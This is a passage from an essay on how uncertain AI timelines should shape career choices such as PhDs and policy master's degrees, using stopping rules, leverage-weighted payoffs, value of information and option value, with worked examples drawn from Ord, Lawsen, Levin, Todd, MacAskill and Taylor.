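This value falls towards zero as retirement approaches. People should therefore invest most when they are young, perhaps by studying full time at first, and then invest less and less as they spend more of their time earning.

A constant yearly chance that AI arrives has the same effect as adding that chance to *q*. If retirement is far off and we ignore interest and fading, a 10% yearly chance makes the expression equal to ten years' worth of *w*, because the expected remaining time is ten years. The stopping rule therefore resembles Ben-Porath's model, with AI acting as early retirement on an unknown date. Ben-Porath's worker knows when she will retire, so her horizon always shortens. But the horizon of someone with a wide forecast can lengthen, so the model's advice to do most of one's learning early no longer follows automatically.

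There is good evidence that people get less education when they expect to have less time to use it. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2013), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied people who had a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease that usually appears in middle age. Each had a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and later learned from a genetic test or early symptoms whether they carried it. Those who learned they carried it completed less education and job training. The estimated elasticity of college attendance was 0.40, meaning that a 10% shorter life expectancy went with about 4% lower attendance.

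Early symptoms could make studying harder whatever the person thinks about the future, so comparisons based on genetic tests are more convincing. But people choose whether to take the test, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney found the same response to a longer horizon in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* (2009). Between 1946 and 1953, the risk of dying in childbirth fell by about 70% in Sri Lanka. Girls could then expect to live longer, but the change did not make them healthier while at school, and it did not affect boys. The paper compares girls with boys across districts where the risk fell by different amounts. The decline raised women's life expectancy at age 15 by 4.1%, female literacy by 2.5% and girls' years of education by 4.0%.

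These studies support the idea behind the stopping rule, but they don't show how strongly the student should respond. The people in them, or their parents, were deciding about private benefits, such as wages, that last as long as the person can work. Unlike a Sri Lankan girl who expected to live longer, the student also has to consider how many others prepare, because her impact depends on it and an early arrival of AI would shorten everybody's horizon at once.

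A carrier of the Huntington's mutation also has far better information than the student. A genetic test can almost certainly establish whether someone has the mutation, though not when symptoms will start, while the student has to choose among forecasts that differ by decades. The studies also measure what people did, which may have been more or less than was best for them.

### Projects that take years to pay off

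Lawsen's method is close to correct for a project that has most of its effect at one time. Ord applies it to writing a book. It takes about five years to plan a book, get a contract, write it, wait for the publisher and then wait another year or more for it to have an effect. Ord gives roughly a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. The book would have to be 1.25 times as good to match a project that has its effect immediately.

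The result depends on the forecast. Under Metaculus's forecast for the higher bar, a book begun in January 2027 would keep a little under half its value, so it would have to be more than twice as good as the alternative. Many worthwhile books might still be that much better than a series of blog posts that few people read.

While deciding whether to write *The Precipice*, a book about the risk of human extinction, Ord worried that AGI might come too soon for it to have much impact. The book came out in time, and people working on those risks have told Ord that it inspired them. For some years afterwards Ord thought it was too late to write another book, but now considers that argument weaker than it seemed.

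Ord also lists PhDs among the kinds of work that can take years to pay off, along with starting a research field, founding an organisation, building a movement, making a major career change and climbing the ranks of a government. Most of these would be worse than quicker options if only the next three years counted. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. On Ord's forecast, work keeps 80% of its value after a 5-year wait and about 60% after a 10-year wait, so an option that was twice as good as a quick alternative would usually still be better. Ord has no data on how often the gap between people's options is that large, and it probably isn't for someone choosing between two similar jobs.

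Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people had joined 17 years later, and Ord estimates that the result was thousands of times the impact of giving alone. He also cites AI governance. Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field when he first described it to Ord about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners.

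Both examples are successes chosen by someone who took part in or watched them, so they don't show what a typical founder should expect. Many new organisations close within a few years, and some of the 10,000 members would have given to charity anyway. Both also depend on growth, which makes them especially vulnerable to AI arriving early. If Giving What We Can had grown from its two founders to 10,000 members at a constant percentage rate, it would have had only about 25 members after five years. Someone starting such an organisation today would have to weigh the small chance of reaching the later years against the very large membership it could have by then. The equal-years formula would overstate how much of her impact she keeps if AI comes early.

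### Research degrees

A PhD often resembles a junior research job, though the first year or two of an American one can be mostly classes. Lawsen calls it badly wrong to model a PhD as a pure delay of four to six years, as if the student did nothing useful before graduating. Lawsen cites Alex Turner's thesis and a paper by Collin Burns, then in the second year of a PhD, as examples of useful AI safety research by students. Two successes can't show what the average student contributes, but they are enough to reject the assumption that students contribute nothing.

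Counting this work lowers the productivity growth a student needs to justify continuing. If she has a fraction *f* of the yearly impact she would have after leaving, she gives up only the remaining 1 − *f* by continuing, so her productivity has to grow by (1 − *f*)/*m* a year, where *m* is her expected number of years left. With ten expected years left and 40% of her later impact while studying, she needs growth of 6% a year instead of 10%.

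Lawsen also argues that a PhD replaces a person's most junior years of work rather than delaying her whole career. Suppose a researcher's yearly output would grow steadily from 1 unit in her first year to 10 in her tenth, when AI arrives, for a total of 55. If a four-year PhD pushed everything back, she would only get through her sixth year's output and would produce 21 units, or 38% of that total. But if studying taught her as much as working would have, she could start at her fifth-year level and produce 45 units, or 82%. A PhD that teaches general research skills but little about her eventual job would fall in between.

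For some jobs, there is no quicker way in than a PhD. Universities rarely appoint professors without one, and having one can help an adviser be taken seriously in government. A person who skips the degree takes a different path and spends some time learning the basics there too, so she doesn't gain the full six years. Many jobs in AI safety don't require a PhD, and Lawsen thinks it is a mistake to begin one before finding out whether such a job is available. A reader who had avoided a PhD replied that doing so had made it harder to learn rigorous research and gain credibility, but that the freedom to choose which skills to learn was worth it.

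Lawsen's main claim is that personal fit matters more than timelines. PhDs can be very hard, both emotionally and intellectually. They also vary enormously, for example in how much guidance supervisors give and whether students work alone or with a large team. A student might do excellent research with a good supervisor but give up after three miserable years elsewhere, and that difference could easily change her impact by more than the factor of 2.2 in Lawsen's calculation.

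One reader accepted most of this but objected to the title, arguing that if timelines have become shorter, fewer people should do PhDs, and those who do should need a better fit. The stopping rule suggests that the reader is right once timelines are fairly short. When the expected remaining time falls from 25 years to 20, the bar rises only from 4% to 5%, and most people can ignore the change. When it falls from ten years to five, the bar rises from 10% to 20%, which could rule out many degrees. Another reader thought that even this understated the urgency, because early work may count for more than later work.

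Short timelines could also make the research itself less useful. Timelines are more likely to be short if companies can reach AGI by scaling up current methods. In that case, much of the important safety work would have to be done on the most advanced models, which academics often can't access or afford to run. Lawsen also warns that students can't always choose a topic relevant to alignment. A PhD on an unrelated subject, done purely to build skills, would be of little use if AGI arrives before it ends.

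Scientists still disagreed about this in 2026. *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (Huxiu, 2026) reports a talk that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, gave to young scientists at Stanford in June. Sohl-Dickstein thinks AGI may arrive within three years, which would make the usual route from a PhD through postdoctoral work to a permanent post much riskier than it looks. A single prompt to a new model might soon surpass two years of a researcher's work. Sohl-Dickstein therefore advised choosing problems where growing computing power helps, and recommended fields including AI safety, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and policy.

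*On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, 2026) gives nearly the opposite advice about the degree itself. Phillip Isola, who teaches at MIT, thinks this is one of the most exciting times to begin a PhD in AI. He tells students who fear that their topic won't make sense in a few years that they can change direction as the field advances. He adds that they may have more influence by working in public than by working secretly inside a company, and that a breakthrough might take ten times as long as predicted.

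Isola's first point addresses the risk of obsolescence better than the risk of being too late. A student who can switch topics in 2029 is less likely to finish a thesis that AI has made pointless, but that flexibility doesn't help her if the people who decide how to build and control AI have made their choices by the time she publishes. She would do better to pick a supervisor who will let her work on those choices from the first year, so that she contributes something even if she never graduates.

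## Which possible dates should count most

Lawsen's method and the share-kept formula both treat a year of work as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. But a year spent on AI safety might change far more if AI arrives in 2028, when few people are ready, than if it arrives in 2045, after thousands of experts and most governments have spent decades on the problem. The student should therefore weight each date by its probability multiplied by the difference she could make if AI arrived then.

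Suppose she gives a 90% chance to AI arriving next spring, when she could do nothing about it, and a 10% chance to it arriving in 2040, when she could do a lot. Her choice should depend entirely on the 2040 case, because that is the only one she could affect.

The impact of a path *a* if AI arrives in year *t* is the product of two things:

Iₐ(t) = L(t) × wₐ(t)

L(t) is leverage, or how much a given amount of work changes outcomes if transformative AI arrives in year *t*. The other factor, wₐ(t), is how much effective work she would have done in time on that path. Each date's weight is its probability times its leverage, P(T = t) × L(t). Two people with the same forecast who do the same kind of work should use the same weights, but their values of *w* can be very different.

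With only two cases, leverage multiplies the odds. If short timelines have three times the leverage of medium ones, someone who considers them equally likely should choose as though short timelines had a 75% probability, or odds of 3 to 1. If the student filled in her payoff table without considering leverage, a multiplier of 3 raises the sprint path's payoff under short timelines from 5 to 15 and lowers the break-even probability from 91% to 76%. If her training would be worth 10 instead of 50, the multiplier lowers the break-even probability from 62% to 35%, so at even odds she would switch from investing to sprinting.

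### A master's degree in public policy

In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin, who works on US AI policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applies this idea to a two-year master's degree. The student would enrol in January 2027 and graduate in December 2028. From then until the end of 2036, she would have 40% more impact each year than if she had gone straight into an entry-level policy job. The boost would end then because the rest of her CV would matter more. Her yearly impact is otherwise constant.

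Someone who treats the median date as a deadline finds no difference in impact between starting work in 2027 and starting in 2029 after the degree. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, starting in 2027 gives her seven years of work. Starting in 2029 gives her five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is equivalent to seven. When Levin uses a range of possible dates instead, the degree comes out barely ahead.

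Levin then asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Companies and governments have probably made some of them already. They will make others around the time that AI first becomes dangerous enough to cause human extinction, and if humanity survives, it will still have to decide how to use AI's abilities. Decision importance is each period's share of the total importance of these decisions. Levin takes the shares from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. These dates are noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecast for the technology, which is about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031.

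If her impact is proportional to the importance of the periods she works in, skipping the degree is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 up to the end of 2036. Taking the degree is worth nothing in the first period and 1.4 × 45 = 63 in the next two. The years after 2036 add the same amount to both options, so taking the degree is slightly better.

The last step is to weight each period by leverage. Levin uses a weight of 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 for later years. Multiplying these by decision importance gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the total. Skipping the degree is now worth 90 up to 2036, while taking it is still worth 63.

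| What counts | Value of skipping the degree | Value of taking it | Boost needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before the median date | 7 | 7 | 40% |
| Decision importance | 60 | 63 | 33% |
| Decision importance × leverage | 90 | 63 | 100% |

Levin compares early AI risk to a fire, and concludes that it is better to turn up immediately with a weaker hose.

### How little it takes to change the answer

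The boost has to make up for the decisions she misses while studying. Counting only decision importance, she misses 15 points and the boost applies to 45, so the degree has to raise her yearly impact by at least a third. Tripling the weight of the period she misses triples the boost she needs, so the degree would have to double her yearly impact.

A much smaller multiplier would reverse the answer. At 1.2, the period she misses counts for 18, the same amount that a 40% boost adds to 45, so any multiplier above 1.2 favours skipping the degree.

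The evidence for the 3 is weak. Levin got it by roughly adapting the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal Coefficient Giving survey, and warns that it may be totally wrong. Levin also thinks the arguments for more extreme ratios are about as good as those for milder ones. The example only needs the multiplier to be above 1.2. The 1/3 makes no difference, because the degree has stopped helping by 2037. If the degree's benefits lasted forever, she would need a boost of 18% without the leverage weights and 77% with them.

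Small changes in the probabilities matter just as much. If Greenblatt had said 19% before 2029 and 36% after 2036, the degree would be the worse choice even without leverage weights. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, he already raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, and described his guesses as unstable. Someone who also accepts the November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues would probably add more than four percentage points to the probability for the years before 2029.

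The example also counts work only towards decisions made in the same period. A briefing from 2028 can influence a law parliament passes in 2030, which makes early work more valuable than it appears in the example. But a new employee may spend a year learning the job before anyone acts on her memos, and by then half of the triple-weighted period is over.

Levin considers master's degrees a fairly flexible investment and isn't against all of them. If AI doesn't arrive before 2029, the degree is quite useful. Research aimed at later dates is riskier, because the researcher also has to guess what AI development will look like by then. Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's and will probably not go back.

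### Reasons to give short timelines extra weight

The most common argument for giving early dates more weight is neglectedness. If AI arrives in 2028, few people will have had the chance to work on its risks, so each of them will matter more. If it arrives much later, world leaders will probably have turned their attention to the problem, and existing projects will have had time to produce results. In his Forethought essay, Ord accepts that neglectedness makes direct work more valuable now, and suggests that in some cases it matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

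People who worry about AI risk may also have unusually good access now. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, notes that many of them work at or collaborate with the leading AI companies. They would probably lose much of the influence this gives them if a government took over AI development or the most important projects moved to China.

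However, Ord thinks people already working on AI risk are giving short timelines a lot of extra weight, perhaps too much, though he isn't sure what they are all working on. If he is right, short timelines are less neglected than the size of the field would suggest, so one more person preparing for 2028 adds less.

Early dates are also easier to plan for. If AI arrives in the next two years, we probably know which companies and countries will build it, what methods they will use and who will be in government. By 2035, the United States will have held two more presidential elections, and today's leading companies may no longer be ahead. Ord points out that large language models didn't exist nine years ago, so someone planning for 2035 may be planning for the wrong technology. Greenblatt also expects a psychological benefit, since people tend to think more practically about the near future.

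Another reason to focus on early dates is that AI may be more dangerous if it arrives soon. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney considers someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall. Much of the remaining risk may come from AI arriving unusually early, so that the typical catastrophe happens by a date when she gives AI only about a 20% chance of having arrived. If she cares most about preventing a catastrophe, she should concentrate on early dates, even though she thinks AI will probably arrive later.

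But higher risk doesn't always mean higher leverage. If the chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as people put in more effort, a little extra effort raises *p* by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest when success and failure are equally likely. If the risk of failure is 50% under short timelines and 10% under long ones, the same extra effort raises *p* about 2.8 times as much under short timelines (0.25/0.09). If the risks are 90% and 50%, it raises *p* about 2.8 times as much under long ones. Delaney refers to this kind of curve when explaining why someone very pessimistic might focus on longer timelines, where success is more likely.

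In a comment on Ord's essay, Greenblatt makes a case for short timelines that includes many of these points, and adds that work aimed at short timelines transfers fairly well to longer ones. Such work usually does little harm if AI turns out to be far away, while work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones. A researcher who learns to monitor the AI models of 2027 will probably still find much of that knowledge useful in the early 2030s, but a recruitment drive that takes fifteen years to produce senior officials will have achieved almost nothing by 2028.

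In the student's table, good transfer means the sprint path's 2 under medium timelines is too low. Raising it to 30, as if she kept learning on the job, lowered the break-even probability from 91% to 80%, and adding a leverage multiplier of 3 lowers it to 57%. She then only has to consider short timelines somewhat more likely than not, rather than nearly certain.

MacAskill and Taylor agree that direct work on short timelines builds a research community that can later turn to other problems, but warn that people can't always postpone long-term work without losing something. Building a movement, for example, takes many steps that have to happen in order, so people can't rush through them all at the end.

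Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines seem a bit stronger, and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast instead of the median. On Ord's forecast, that means about 2033 instead of 2038. Delaney calls this very simplistic. A student who treated 2033 as a deadline would rule out a doctorate she would finish in 2034, even though on Ord's forecast there is roughly a two-in-three chance that AI will arrive after she finishes.

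### How fast early work loses its advantage

Benjamin Todd had already objected to Lawsen's 45% figure for a six-year delay on similar grounds. In a March 2023 reply to *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, he argued that the calculation considerably understated the urgency because it treated a year of work before AGI as equally valuable whether it came early or late.

Todd's main example was recruiting people into AI safety. The field was probably growing by at least 40% a year, and if timelines were short, it would probably still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived. If someone's work brought that growth forward by a year, the field would be 10–20% larger then. Todd concluded that a year of such work in 2023 might be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of it a decade later. Over ten years, a field grows by a factor of 2.6 at 10% a year and 6.2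 at 20%, and it would have to average about 26% a year to grow by a factor of 10.

Research also has to happen in sequence, because one experiment suggests the next. A hundred people working for one year would achieve much less than ten people working for ten years. An additional researcher may therefore be worth several times as much now as just before AI arrives.

These effects could change the stopping rule more than any plausible revision to the forecast. If the value of work falls by a rate *g* each year, and the chance of AI arriving is the same every year, preparation is worth continuing only while

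h′(s) / h(s) > 1 / m(s) + g

With ten expected years left, the student's productivity has to grow by 10% a year for the doctorate to be worth finishing. If the value of work also falls by 15% a year, the required growth rises to 25%. Many doctorates would meet the first requirement but not the second.

Todd also suggested that if someone thought short (under ten years), medium and long AI timelines were equally likely, it might be best for people to divide their effort 70%, 15% and 15% among them. If those shares simply reflected leverage, the short timeline would have nearly five times the leverage of either of the others. Todd presented the figures as an illustration and said the size of these effects was hard to estimate.

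Lawsen replied that this was worth including, but that the original calculation had left out many other things, several of which favor later work. People who work shortly before AGI arrives will have a much better idea of what it will look like, so they will waste less effort on problems that never occur. Experienced researchers may also become more valuable as the field grows, because most newcomers are junior and need someone to direct them. Todd agreed that work can become more valuable closer to AGI, and accepted that the first reply should have said so.

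Whether *g* is positive therefore depends on the job. *g* is probably large for someone who recruits people or starts a new line of research, since others build on the results for years. It may be close to zero or negative for someone who tests AI systems just before release, because she can't test a system that doesn't exist yet. The student would need to know which of these jobs her degree leads to.

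MacAskill and Taylor also start from a growing community, citing past growth of about 10–25% a year in the effective altruism movement, but they treat this growth as a reason to expect more impact on longer timelines. The two views are compatible because a growing community can achieve more in 2035 than in 2027, with more researchers, money and knowledge, while one extra person may add less because so many others are already there.

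### What a future without takeover would be worth

Most discussions of leverage focus on how much someone could reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI seizes control from humanity. MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

That future could still go badly. For example, a few people might use AI to take control of nearly all the world's resources, or a society might permanently commit to values it chose in a hurry. When AI arrives may affect how likely these failures are.

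MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might have fully automated AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They each estimated the chance that a world that had avoided takeover would also get past four other obstacles, and multiplied the results. For the first two dates, their estimates were:

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
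|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Putting people with good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding failures to improve those values or reach fair compromises | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future (all four multiplied) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

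Averting takeover is therefore 1.29 times as valuable in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times on MacAskill's. Reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Taylor's values are four to five times MacAskill's, but the comparison depends only on the ratio between dates.

A later date isn't always better. They both rate 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect China and other authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. The main problem with 2027 is that AI would probably improve very suddenly, making it easier for a small group to seize power.

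MacAskill and Taylor admit that these numbers are fragile. They expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, but after doing the exercise they found this far from obvious. They say that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have put 2027 ahead. They want readers to conclude that the value of the future belongs in the calculation, which is true whatever the right ratio is.

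The ratios are too small to make Levin's master's degree the better choice. If the multiplier of 3 measures only how much risk a year of work removes, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 leaves about 2.3 or 1.9, and the degree is better only below 1.2. But for someone who started with a multiplier of 1.5, the result would be about 1.16 or 0.97, and the degree would be the better choice.

MacAskill and Taylor's conclusions depend on the kind of work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can probably do the most to reduce the risk of takeover if AI comes early. Skilled people are likely to be scarcer than money on short timelines, and these people may be able to reduce the risk enough to outweigh the lower value of the future.

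Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to start organisations or train researchers. AI is also more likely to improve gradually if it arrives later, which could leave a period when AI workers are about as capable as people but still under human control. Funders could then hire as many AI workers as they could afford, without the delays of recruiting and training people.

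For people who want to improve the future after humanity has avoided takeover, the calculation is different:

trajectory impact = improvement in the future × chance of avoiding takeover

This work achieves nothing if AI takes over, so it is worth more on timelines where takeover is less likely. MacAskill and Taylor think longer timelines are probably safer, because more people will have worked on the problem and AI will probably improve more slowly. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% on an early date and 85% on a late one, the same improvement would be worth 1.4 times as much on the late date. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether people could achieve larger or smaller improvements later, so they only tentatively recommend focusing on dates around 2045.

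Greenblatt finds this the most sympathetic objection to focusing on short timelines. It would succeed if much of the effort should go towards improving the future after takeover is avoided and that work has more leverage on longer timelines. He currently rejects both claims, but is very unsure.

### Why the same forecast can support opposite choices

Even if everyone agreed on the weight of each date, they shouldn't all make the same choice, because people differ in how much work they could do by then. MacAskill and Taylor use "leverage" for a person's whole expected impact in a scenario, including the effect of any skills and money she has by then. For a career choice, it is clearer to use L(t) only for how responsive the world is to a given amount of work, and *w* for how much work a particular person could do.

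Todd discussed the personal side in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Someone who has worked her way up in government for ten years may already hold an influential position, and may be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Qureshi's summary describes the two as having "wildly different leverage", though they differ in *w*, since they face the same world.

Compare the student with a senior official who is thinking about leaving her post for a doctorate. The student's payoffs come from her original table. The official's are equally invented, but in line with the lower end of Todd's range, she can achieve ten times as much as the student if timelines are short:

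| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Student starts work now | 5 | 2 |
| Student stays in education | 0 | 50 |
| Official stays in her post | 50 | 50 |
| Official leaves for a doctorate | 0 | 60 |

If short timelines have three times the leverage, the student should start work now only if she thinks their probability is above 76%, while the official should stay in her post if she thinks it is above about 6%. If they agree on any probability between these two, they should still make opposite choices. Without the extra leverage, the range would be wider, from 17% to 91%. For these two people, the right choice therefore depends more on their situation than on the exact multiplier.

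Todd likewise advises younger people to generally focus on somewhat longer scenarios, in which they would be in a much better position to help. Established people gain less from more career capital, so they can focus on the shortest ones. Delaney similarly thinks that staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines, while high-school students should focus on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

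For most people, Todd suggests aiming for a date a little later than the shortest scenario, because their ability to help is rising while the leverage of work on AI is falling. Todd puts the best year where the two curves cross. Strictly, the product of ability and leverage peaks when ability is rising at the same proportional rate as leverage is falling. If leverage falls by 15% a year, a later date is better as long as ability grows by more than about 18% a year. The probability of each date also matters, since there is little point in being perfectly prepared for a year in which AI almost certainly won't arrive.

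The master's degree example leaves out this kind of growth by assuming that the student has the same impact in her first week as in her fifth year. Suppose instead that each of her first two years on the job would have only a fraction of the impact of a later year. If the degree replaced those beginner years, as Lawsen argues a PhD partly does, it would be the better choice whenever that fraction was below 40%, even with Levin's weight of 3. But if she still had to spend two years as a beginner after graduating, the degree would almost never be the better choice, since it would only postpone her more productive years. She could learn which case is closer to hers by asking employers whether they give master's graduates more responsible work from the start.

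Around 2016, 80,000 Hours told readers that it was a good time to work on AI. According to Todd, the people who followed that advice are now often very senior in the main nonprofits, safety research teams and governments, which is some evidence of how much a decade can add. This is the best case for investing, because it describes the people who stayed and did well. Someone who starts in 2027 and rises just as fast would reach the same position around 2037, when the decision importance that Greenblatt assigned to the years up to 2036 would have passed.

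Experience outside AI can also count towards career stage. Todd says organisations working on AI risk often struggle to fill roles in management, accounting and hiring, and also need people in communications and policy. An experienced head of human resources who has never worked on AI may therefore be closer to the official than to the student. She already has a skill these organisations need, so she should give more weight to early dates than a 22-year-old who has read about AI risk for years should.

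Which dates matter also depends on the choice of work. Delaney expects policy work inside AI companies to be useful even on very short timelines, and US government policy work to be useful on nearly all timelines. Policy work in China, or in countries with less influence over AI, is more useful on medium and longer timelines. MacAskill and Taylor add that a politician who wins a state or junior national office needs time to move from it to a more influential one. A student who isn't sure which dates to plan for could therefore study something that qualifies her for US government policy work, and look for a part-time job in it before she graduates.

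## What waiting for more information is worth

If the student can't decide which dates to plan for, she may want to put off choosing until she knows more. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing instead of after. Suppose an infallible forecaster offered to tell her whether timelines were short or medium. In her original payoff table, sprinting achieved 5 units under short timelines and 2 under medium ones, while investing achieved 0 and 50. She would therefore sprint if timelines were short, achieving 5 units, and invest if they were medium, achieving 50.

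At even odds, that gives her an expected impact of 27.5. Investing without asking would give her 25, so the answer is worth 2.5 units. If waiting for the answer reduced her impact by the same share whether timelines were short or long, she should wait only if that share were below 2.5/27.5, or about 9%. If she thought short timelines were 90% likely, the answer would raise her expected impact from 5 to 9.5, and she should wait only if the share were below about 47%.

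| Chance of short timelines | Best choice without the answer | Expected impact without it | Expected impact with it | Largest share worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Invest | 25 | 27.5 | 9% |
| 80% | Invest | 10 | 14 | 29% |
| 90% | Invest | 5 | 9.5 | 47% |
| 95% | Sprint | 4.85 | 7.25 | 33% |
| 99% | Sprint | 4.97 | 5.45 | 9% |

Below the break-even probability of about 91%, she would invest anyway, so the answer helps only if timelines are short, when it gains her 5 units. Above 91% she would sprint anyway, and the answer helps only if timelines are medium, when it gains her 48. If *p* is the probability of short timelines,

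value of perfect information = the smaller of 5p and 48(1 − p)

The two expressions are equal at the break-even probability, which is where information is worth most.

Real forecasters make mistakes, and their information can be worth nothing. Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time, whether timelines are short or long. If the student starts with a 50% probability of short timelines, a forecast of short timelines would raise it to 80%. That is still below 91%, so she would invest whatever the forecaster said. If she started at 90%, the same forecaster would be worth about 2.6 units to her, because a forecast of short timelines would raise her probability to 97% and a forecast of long timelines would lower it to 69%.

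### News that comes too late

So far, waiting has reduced the impact of both paths by the same share. In practice it would hurt the sprint path most, because under short timelines she has only about a year to work. Suppose waiting eliminates the sprint path's 5 units. If she then learns that timelines are short, she can achieve nothing on either path, and if she learns that they are medium, she invests. At even odds her expected impact is 25, the same as if she had invested immediately, so even perfect knowledge is worth nothing because it comes too late to use. If she would otherwise sprint, waiting leaves her worse off. At 95% confidence in short timelines, it lowers her expected impact from 4.85 to 2.5.

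A short wait is less harmful. Suppose she has one year to work under short timelines and 11 years under medium ones, every month of work is worth the same within each case, and she loses one month of work for each month she waits. If the two cases are equally likely, perfect knowledge of which one is true is worth waiting for only if it arrives within about six months. She would gain 1.3 units by waiting three months but lose 2.3 by waiting a year. If she were 90% confident in short timelines, she could wait nearly 11 months.

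It is hard to see where she would get such knowledge. Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear until events are upon us, when only hasty responses will be possible. He fears that some government ministers will hear that experts disagree and pick whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. One mistake listed in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

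But partial news can arrive in time to act on. When the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026, the new forecasts still left human researchers perhaps a year to respond. Someone near her break-even point could have used that news, although most of the uncertainty remained. People inside the leading companies may see the important evidence months before outsiders do, so a student outside those companies may not hear it early.

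### When it pays to keep an option open

Option value is the gain from keeping a later choice open. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, introduce it with a government planning a canal through the Everglades. The canal would permanently damage the ecosystem, but if the government waited, it could still build at any time. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin. Other economists had already recognised this, and McDonald and Siegel added a formula for the margin.

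Suppose a firm can invest in a project whose benefits are worth exactly what it costs, so investing today gains nothing. The value of the benefits has no trend but fluctuates by about 14% a year, and the interest rate is 2%. The right to invest later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost, because the firm can invest if the value of the benefits rises and decline to invest if it falls. The firm should wait until the benefits are worth twice the cost.

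The argument weakens if the opportunity could disappear. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant chance of the benefits suddenly falling to zero has the same effect as a higher interest rate. When the benefits have no trend, the firm should invest once they are worth β/(β − 1) times the cost, where β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) = r + λ

Here σ² is the yearly variance of the benefits' growth (0.02 in this example), r is the interest rate and λ is the yearly chance of sudden loss. If λ is zero, β is 2 and the firm waits until the benefits are twice the cost. If λ is 10%, β rises to 4, so the firm should invest once the benefits are 1.33 times the cost, and the right to wait is worth only about 10.5 cents per dollar.

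A sprint is an opportunity of this kind, because its payoff under short timelines disappears when AI arrives. A researcher who delays a project could also lose it. McDonald and Siegel describe an innovator who delays launching a product, which becomes useless when somebody else releases a better version. A language model could likewise make an unfinished analysis useless by producing a better one.

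The canal example also differs from the student's choice in that waiting is partly irreversible for her. The government can build next year almost exactly what it could have built this year, but the student can't go back and influence a decision that a company made while she was waiting.

Some steps do resemble the canal. If she has found a technique that might help companies build dangerous systems, she can still publish it next month, but she can't withdraw it once others have read it. She would lose little by spending a few weeks asking experienced researchers first, and doing so might prevent serious harm. She should be equally slow to give up a university place for good, or to spend all her savings at once. A job that she can leave at a month's notice needs much less caution. McDonald and Siegel note that if a firm could always get its money back, waiting would have no value.

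Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, studied projects in which a firm spends money in stages, can't build faster than a certain rate, and earns nothing until it finishes. A doctorate is similar if most of its value comes from the finished degree. The firm can usually change its spending as it learns, which makes uncertainty discourage spending even more. A calculation that treats the spending as fixed is therefore a poor guide. The student's table has this flaw because it leaves out her option to change course.

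### Leaving and coming back

Suppose the student stays enrolled but watches for signs of short timelines. If timelines are short, she has a 50% chance of noticing while half of the sprint path's 5 units are still available, so staying enrolled is worth 1.25 units instead of 0. This raises the break-even probability from 91% to 93%. She loses almost nothing by watching but also gains little, because the warning often comes too late.

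She could instead leave now, work for two years and return at the start of 2029. She would then finish her doctorate in 2036 and have nine working years before 2045 instead of 11, which reduces the value of the investment from 50 units to about 41. This plan yields 5 units under short timelines and 41 under medium ones, and it beats staying enrolled if she thinks short timelines are more than 65% likely. If staying enrolled includes the chance of leaving early, that threshold rises to 71%.

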